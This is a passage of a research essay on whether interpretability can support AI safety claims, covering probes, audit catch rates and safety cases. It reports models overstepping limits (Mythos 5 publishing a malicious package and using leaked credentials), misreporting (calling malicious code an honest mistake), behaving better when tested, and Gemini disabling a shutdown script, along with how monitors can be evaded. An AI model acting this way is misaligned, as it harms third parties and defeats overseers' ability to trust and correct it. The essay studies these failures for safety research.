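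$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training on labelled requests sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An SAE probe works the same way but uses the list of feature activations $z$ instead of $h$. The SAE calculates $z$ from $h$, so $z$ can't contain information about the request that $h$ lacks. If an SAE probe works better than one trained on $h$, it must be because the features arrange the information in a way that is easier to learn from.

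Researchers had a good reason to expect a probe that relies on a few SAE features to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Suppose most of the harmful requests in the training set are about weapons. An ordinary probe might learn to detect weapons instead of harmful intent, and then miss a request for help with fraud. If the SAE has a feature for harmful intent, the SAE probe might find it and detect both kinds of request.

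In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes for harmful intent built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes on the original activations when tested on data unlike their training data. The team concluded that linear probes perform very well and need little compute, and it made basic SAE research a lower priority. The SAEs may have lacked a suitable feature, or failed to reconstruct the part of the activations that held the relevant information. Either would have given the linear probes an advantage, because they could use any direction in the original activations.

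Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding spurious correlations, detecting poor datasets and training probes that read several tokens, but the researchers then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs. They note that earlier successes mostly came from detailed studies of single examples, with comparisons of varying rigour. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

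These results are evidence against using SAEs as detectors, but not against using activations. A linear probe also reads the model's internal state, though it works without anyone interpreting that state. To show that the activations are necessary, researchers would have to compare the probe with a good classifier that reads only the text, which the comparison between the two kinds of probe doesn't do. That comparison also provides little evidence about problems for which nobody has labelled examples, where an SAE could still help researchers find something to look for.

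### Representations of being tested

Most of the evidence on deployed models comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. A recurring problem is that models can often recognise a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier Claude models. Its good behaviour in tests was therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

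Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations associated with being tested and suppressed them while Sonnet 4.5 worked through test scenarios. The model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Researchers could also try to make the scenarios more realistic, but unlike suppression, that changes the prompt, and the model may still suspect a test without writing so.

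Like other steering experiments, these need a control that makes equally strong changes in random directions. A representation associated with tests may also overlap with others, such as one for acting cautiously. If some features that represent being tested remain active, the experiment will underestimate their effect.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes analyses of the model's internals. The researchers found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts, Transformer reports, though it hadn't written this down. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown and those that gave the model a lot of autonomy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In these scenarios, a developer particularly needs to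 know whether good behaviour is genuine.

Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases, so this is one of the clearer contributions of internal methods. The exact percentage is less certain. If the methods detect a share $s$ of the transcripts in which the model really suspects a test, and wrongly flag a share $f$ of the others, the share they flag in total is

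$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true share. Suppose that $s$ is 80 percent. If $f$ is 5 percent, a flagged share of 29 percent means that the model suspected a test in 32 percent of transcripts. If $f$ is 20 percent, the true figure is only 15 percent. These error rates are invented for illustration. Nobody can measure the real ones directly, because there is no independent record of what a model suspected and didn't write.

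### Evidence of awareness during misconduct

The Mythos Preview card also covers cases in which the model broke rules. Failure-First, a research project with its own study of models that notice a risk and comply anyway, summarises the evidence. Anthropic's SAEs and activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words, regularly revealed representations of rule-breaking, security risk, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of them.

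Interpretability evidence can help determine whether a violation was an accident. If a model deletes a file it had no permission to delete, the action looks the same whether or not the model represented it as forbidden. An active feature for rule-breaking is some evidence that the model did, but the feature might be active only because the text concerns rules. The evidence is stronger if the feature is inactive in similar transcripts where the model has permission, and if changing the feature alters what the model does.

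Analysis of the model's internals was used more to explain incidents than to discover them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after staff had begun using Mythos Preview under monitoring. The company had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but found it hard to test long tasks on a network in that time.

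In June 2026, Anthropic reported similar evidence in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. But Anthropic has since said that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as investigators later found in the model's cybersecurity tests.

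### What activations added to an incident investigation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

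Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the model's actions, but it now says it relied too heavily on what the model wrote. The later assessment combined several methods to examine whether those actions depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation.

The strongest evidence that the model's belief in a simulation was not the main reason for the attack came from resampling. The researchers returned to a point in the transcript, edited the information shown to the model and ran it again. Making it clearer that the systems were real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. If the belief had been the main reason for the attack, weaker evidence against it should have had more effect.

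The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results the model had received during the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers questioned the model about the incident, it gave inconsistent answers. It was more likely to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its reply.

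The interpretability analyses also suggested a mismatch, but only "weakly", according to Anthropic. In some cases, the model's statements may have been inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. In another incident, the analyses weakly suggested that an internal research model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it had reached a full replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of the resampled runs it continued the attack.

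Anthropic could therefore have reached its main conclusion, that the models reasoned in a biased way, without looking at activations. The activations still had some value as further evidence with different weaknesses, because the model's written reasoning had misled the first investigators. New monitors that Anthropic tested also read this kind of reasoning, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor based on activations might not share that weakness, but the activation evidence was weak and came from a long investigation, so it doesn't show that such a monitor would have worked.

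### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In October, Anthropic examined another set of Mythos 5 transcripts, from tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

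XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After trying permitted methods and failing, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, which it had linked to its target without adequate checks. When someone warned that the code was malicious, the model called this an honest mistake, appeared to correct it and tried to add the code again. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no actual harm.

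AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much investigators can learn about a model's reasons from its behaviour. The researchers ran the model in simulated copies of the test and asked it questions about what the test allowed. It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

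This is good evidence that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the attacks. It doesn't show what the model represented when it attacked, because a question can prompt the model to consider something that played no part in its earlier reasoning. Activations recorded during the attack could in principle distinguish a model that never represented the harm from one that did and attacked anyway.

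Both organisations found that newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, and internal methods might also help explain why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations fit the models' behaviour in the test. Suppressing representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could provide some evidence. If the attacks returned, and equally strong random changes had no such effect, AISI's explanation would become more likely.

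### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

So far, most of this internal evidence has come from developers studying their own models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works.

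Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. According to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the work is mainly meant to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

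Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Apollo, by comparison, will assess specific claims, including whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and will publish two reports. An assessor whose main audience is the developer can still find serious problems, and its advice may come early enough to change a training run, but outsiders will have less evidence for judging the results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports broader criticism from safety researchers, who say the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

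Monitoring a training run also differs from auditing a finished model. Researchers can compare successive versions of the model, as Minder and colleagues did on a small scale, and look for unintended changes. Goodfire's publications will be most useful for judging this approach if they include cases where a change in the activations revealed a problem before OpenAI's behavioural tests did, and if they report the number of false alarms.

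## Whether a finding can support a safety claim

The investigations of Mythos 5 started from something the model had already done. Before a release, however, a developer usually wants assurance that a model has no hidden goal and no trigger that would make it sabotage its users. Interpretability methods are much better suited to investigating a known behavior than to providing this assurance.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

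The claim that a model contains a particular mechanism can rest on a partial explanation of the model. Suppose researchers find a mechanism that makes a model write insecure code for one particular company. Switching it off stops the insecure code, and equally strong changes elsewhere in the model don't. The developer has a good reason not to release the model, even if nobody understands the other 99 percent of it. The rest of the model may contain a second mechanism with the same effect, or something that usually keeps the first one inactive, but nothing there can make the finding false.

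If researchers claim that a model lacks a certain mechanism, that mechanism could still be in any part of the model they haven't explained. To support the claim, they need to know their coverage, meaning the share of such mechanisms that their search would have found. The usual scores for explanations don't measure coverage. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million adds almost nothing to the variation in a model's behaviour, so an explanation could leave it out and score almost as well.

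Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge show how a claim that a model lacks something can be wrong. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" a subject and then check that it does badly on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour on certain inputs. Finding the knowledge in one place refutes the claim that it has gone, but finding nothing would not have proved the claim, because the knowledge could have been somewhere Shone and Dunlap didn't look.

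Researchers can prove that a very small network lacks a particular behavior by running every input or by deriving a guarantee from the weights. Nobody can do either for a large language model, so the realistic alternative is an audit that catches a known share of problems.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden problem, and the audit gives a false alarm on 5 percent of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a problem and 900 don't. An audit that catches 75 percent of problems clears 25 of the 100 and 855 of the 900, so a model that passes has a 25 in 880 chance of having a problem, or 2.8 percent. If the audit catches only 25 percent of problems, it clears 75 of the 100, and the chance is 75 in 930, or about 8 percent.

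In general, if $p$ is the probability before the audit, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}, \qquad P(\text{problem} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 10 percent and $f$ at 5 percent, the results are:

| Catch rate | Chance of a problem after a clean audit | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
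|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 63% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

Even the weakest of these audits is useful when it raises an alarm, because the chance of a problem more than triples, to 36 percent. When it finds nothing, the developer learns little. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise the chance of a problem after an alarm to 74 percent, but would barely affect the value of a clean result. Researchers who want to show that a problem exists therefore need fewer false alarms, while those who want to rule one out need a higher catch rate.

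Researchers can also investigate an alarm by changing the suspicious feature, looking for it in similar transcripts and trying to reproduce the behaviour. After a clean result, they can only run another audit.

A second audit helps only if it can find problems that the first one missed. If two audits each catch 75 percent of problems and their errors are independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a problem from 10 percent to about 0.8 percent. If the two audits always give the same result, the chance stays at 2.8 percent, the same as after one clean audit. With a neuron audit and an SAE audit, the chance would probably fall somewhere in between, since both use the same activations and may miss the same problems.

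### Planted problems and natural ones

Researchers can measure a catch rate only on models whose problems they already know, which in practice means problems that someone planted. The number of planted problems limits what such a test can show. AuditBench, for example, has 14 planted behaviours, and an audit that caught them all would establish with 95 percent confidence only that it catches at least 81 percent of problems of the same kind. For an audit that finds nothing to lower the chance of a problem from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, its catch rate must be just over 99 percent. Demonstrating that rate would require catching about 350 planted problems in a row.

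The second difficulty is that natural problems may differ in kind from planted ones, which a larger benchmark would not solve. Researchers plant the problems they have thought of, usually with a short round of training on a narrow subject, and this training can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

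Planted problems could also be harder to catch than natural ones, because researchers often train models not to confess them, whereas a model that picked up a bad habit by accident may have no tendency to hide it. So the catch rate for planted problems could be too high or too low as an estimate for natural ones, and nobody knows by how much. If an audit catches 75 percent of planted problems but only 25 percent of natural ones, a developer who relies on the first figure will think the remaining risk is 2.8 percent when it is 8 percent.

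Findings on ordinary models help, but they don't supply a catch rate either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such autoencoders helped to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their descriptions of the model's activations revealed cases where Opus believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Since such descriptions can be false, the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. These checks are good evidence that the cases they found are real, but they can't show how many others the descriptions missed.

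### Training against the detector

A catch rate can also fall because a developer acts on the audit. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models have a problem and that the audit catches 75 of them. If the developer discards every model that fails, 2.8 percent of the remaining models have the problem. Suppose instead that the developer retrains each failed model until it passes. If retraining removes the problem half the time and otherwise only hides it from the audit, all 1,000 models now pass, and about 6 percent of them have the problem. If retraining only hides problems, the figure is 10 percent, the same as before the audit, so passing is no evidence that a model lacks the problem.

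The same thing happens more gradually when a developer includes a detector's score in the training objective. Training changes whatever lowers the score most easily, which might be the problem itself or the way the model represents it. Unlearning methods are a similar case, since they changed how a model behaved on a subject without reliably removing what it knew.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of training and not using its results to choose between versions of a model. This protection is incomplete, because training against one detector may also defeat another that relies on similar signals.

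### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways, for example. For interpretability to support one, the developer would first have to state a claim that evidence could count against. "The model has no hidden goals" is too broad. Researchers could look for a counterexample to a more precise claim, such as "The model doesn't recognise tests and behave better because of it".

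The case would then need to give the audit's catch rate and false-alarm rate, along with the number and kind of models used to measure them. It shouldn't give only a final probability, because that depends on how likely the reader thought a problem was beforehand. With a catch rate of 75 percent, an audit that finds no problem would lower a reader's estimate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, or from 50 percent to 21 percent.

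Error rates on one set of inputs are weak evidence of error rates on others, so the safety case also has to list which layers and components the researchers examined, on what kinds of text, and which forms of the problem their method could not have detected. A monitor that reads the residual stream during English conversations might miss a trigger that works only in long coding sessions.

Researchers have to commit to their methods before they see the results. If an audit team tries ten tools and reports only the one that found nothing, that result means very little. Eftekharizadeh set each measurement, control and decision rule before looking at the relevant test data, analysed each test set once, and reported the two methods abandoned during development. The study's rules also prohibit choosing a layer because an intervention works there and then presenting that success as a finding. Audit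 teams could follow the same rules with little extra work.

Finally, outsiders should run the tests that matter most. They have less reason than the developer's employees to stop looking for problems, and if they don't know which problems were planted, they can't tune their tools to find them. They would also need permission to publish their misses and false alarms, because readers can't work out an audit's error rates from its successes alone.

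In a useful result, auditors might find the sabotage triggers in 190 of 200 models where an outside group had planted them, wrongly flag 4 of 200 normal models, and find nothing in the model awaiting release. The developer would not have used the audit to train or select that model. If natural triggers are as easy to find as planted ones, these results would lower a 10 percent chance of such a trigger to about 0.6 percent. No developer has published anything close to this for a leading model.

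### One finding and two claims

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. One risk they list of using such claims for safety is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. One well-known result can support a useful claim or create this false confidence, depending on how readers interpret it.

In Anthropic's original tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 percent. Anthropic then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting the difference between its activations for a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. According to Google DeepMind, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

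The modest claim is that Sonnet behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The researchers could check this without knowing how the model recognises a test or which circuits are involved. The result was also immediately useful because it showed that a score of 0 percent was no evidence of alignment.

The main threat to this claim is that subtracting any large vector might make a model misbehave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this a core difficulty of such experiments. Eftekharizadeh's results suggest that a comparison with random directions isn't enough. A stricter control would be a vector computed in the same way from prompts that differ in something other than testing. An effect passed its control in one of Eftekharizadeh's four models, but the edits differed in size, so even that result is hard to interpret.

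The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that Sonnet misbehaves at most 8 percent of the time when it isn't being tested. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, so the true rate might be higher. If the subtraction also disrupted the model in other ways, the true rate might be lower. Both figures also come from one set of scenarios, which the researchers chose because they might provoke misbehaviour, so neither measures how often Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use.

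### Could an audit ever be reliable enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks interpretability findings can support safety claims. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he compares the long-term aim to an MRI scan that would have a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic mainly because research had moved quickly from single neurons to features and circuits, and because teams had found planted flaws in early auditing games.

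Detecting "most" problems is a modest target if the aim is to show that a model has none. If an audit that catches just over half of all problems found nothing, the chance that the model has a problem would fall only from 10 percent to a little over 5. Amodei also imagines developers working like doctors, who scan a patient, prescribe a treatment and then scan again. That comparison can break down because training, unlike a drug, can change a model so that it passes the second scan without being fixed.

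Neel Nanda accepts that interpretability can provide evidence of misalignment, but he doesn't think it can rule misalignment out. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't think researchers can realistically untangle enough of the complexity to give the robust guarantees some people want.

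In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says that proving a model contains no deception is only one, rather narrow, way for the field to be useful. He suggests it could also help explain particular incidents. Suppose a company catches its model putting a serious security flaw into code that monitors AI systems. The model may have been confused, or it may have acted deliberately. He expects the company won't respond properly unless someone can make a rigorous case for what happened and why. An explanation of one incident is a presence claim, and partial understanding may be enough to support it.

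Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how far the catch rate can rise. It could pass 50 percent, as Amodei predicts, and still never reach the level a guarantee requires, as Nanda predicts. An audit with a 75 percent catch rate would be well worth having as one safeguard among several, but a developer couldn't rely on it alone for a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

### The case against working from the bottom up

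Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Nanda. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that researchers shouldn't expect to understand a large model by starting with its smallest parts. People who study complex systems such as the weather usually work with large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a series of methods that attracted a lot of interest and then disappointed. They would rather start with representations of whole concepts, such as honesty, and study how these affect behaviour.

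The vector that changed Sonnet's behaviour is close to what they recommend. Google DeepMind notes that SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite the effort researchers had put into them. The small networks that ARC still can't explain also support the argument about the length of explanations. But researchers have found short, accurate explanations for some behaviours in small networks, so the argument shows only that many behaviours may have no such explanation.

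Top-down interpretability doesn't make it any easier to show that something is absent from a model. Here too, researchers can measure the catch rate of a detector based on a direction for dishonesty only on known examples, and the detector can miss a kind of deception that those examples don't include. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a good argument about where to put research effort, but it doesn't provide another way to get a guarantee.

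### Defending complete reverse engineering

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. Google DeepMind gives several reasons for thinking it is still far out of reach, and the evidence on some of them has since changed:

- **Superposition, especially across layers.** Cammarata has since challenged the main evidence for it, though others dispute his conclusion.
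- **Approximation error in SAEs and similar methods, which shows no sign of going away.** This is still true of learned features, but doesn't apply to neurons.
- **Self-repair, which obscures the results of interventions.** Ahmad and colleagues have since found that much of the compensation they measured follows a simple, predictable rule.
- **Long outputs, with repeated sampling and use of tools.** This has probably become a bigger obstacle, since models now work for much longer at a time.
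- **The cost of models designed to be interpretable.** This still rules out building a leading model that way.

Complete reverse engineering therefore looks somewhat less hopeless than it did in 2025, at least for describing a model's parts. Explaining how those parts work together over a long task looks no easier. Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens in the best models is rough, but no published result comes close to refuting it.

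Defenders also have an argument that doesn't depend on recent progress. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone could have planned the most important scientific discoveries by asking how they would be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had them, and they would have done worse if they had considered only work likely to be useful within ten years. The commenter worries that a new generation of safety researchers will give up on understanding intelligence deeply without realising that they could have aimed for it.

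Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team replied that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. They expect such work to attract too many people anyway, because researchers enjoy it. Historical examples like Newton are weaker evidence than they seem, because the many people who followed their curiosity and found nothing are mostly forgotten.

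When the claim is that a mechanism is absent, the defenders' best argument is that only a complete account of the model could show this. ARC hopes to avoid the need for a readable account by estimating the probability of failure from the weights, but it has no such method for language models. The defenders are probably right that a near-guarantee requires something this ambitious, but nobody knows whether it is possible, as their critics say.

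### Google DeepMind's practical turn

Google DeepMind's team now starts each project with a safety problem it wants to help solve, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem in current models on which progress should indicate progress on the safety problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only if these fail. They aim to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory idea is working.

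The team came to this view partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error. Zero error would have been excellent, but the team couldn't say afterwards what a smaller improvement would let researchers do. It learned much more from comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. It concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but usually a poor choice when researchers already know which concept they want to detect.

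One of the team's investigations used simple methods to explain an alarming behaviour, without examining any activations. A model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

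The Gemini finding supports a claim about one behaviour in one setting, and the successful prediction makes that claim fairly convincing. It doesn't show that Gemini would never resist a shutdown for another reason. The method also depends on the model's written reasoning being a good guide to what the model is doing.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that under this approach, the research that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding, because interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete on the same tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals. It adds that natural language autoencoders may fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

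The team replies that a task can measure understanding. In an auditing game, for example, the auditors succeed only if they work out what is wrong with the model. A researcher can also test an explanation by predicting which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. This answers the worry for problems that researchers know how to plant or predict, but it doesn't help much with unknown problems, which an absence claim has to cover. Researchers who judge every method by its success on known tasks may never develop one that covers unknown problems better.

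### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the best-known advocate of breaking a model down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models think at other levels of detail. Its practical aims include detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't show up in a model's words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

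Reading a model's output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore work less well on newer models, which makes developing monitors that read activations more urgent.

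Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced it. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

The change is less abrupt than it may appear, because Lindsey's team had already done the work on Sonnet 4.5 that Google DeepMind cites as an example to follow. The two teams still work somewhat differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey prefers to explore an interesting behaviour freely, and finds objective tasks more useful for checking the final result than for guiding the research.

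These priorities suit the claims that partial understanding can support. An activation monitor that catches one real case of concealed sabotage is valuable, whatever else it misses. But activations don't become better evidence just because written reasoning is becoming less reliable. If we don't know how often a monitor catches problems that arise naturally, a lack of alerts is still weak evidence that a model is safe.

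Developers will want to correct the problems their monitors find during training, but each correction may teach the model to evade the monitor. A developer that wants to cite a monitor's clean result in a safety case would therefore have to decide in advance which monitors it will not use during training.
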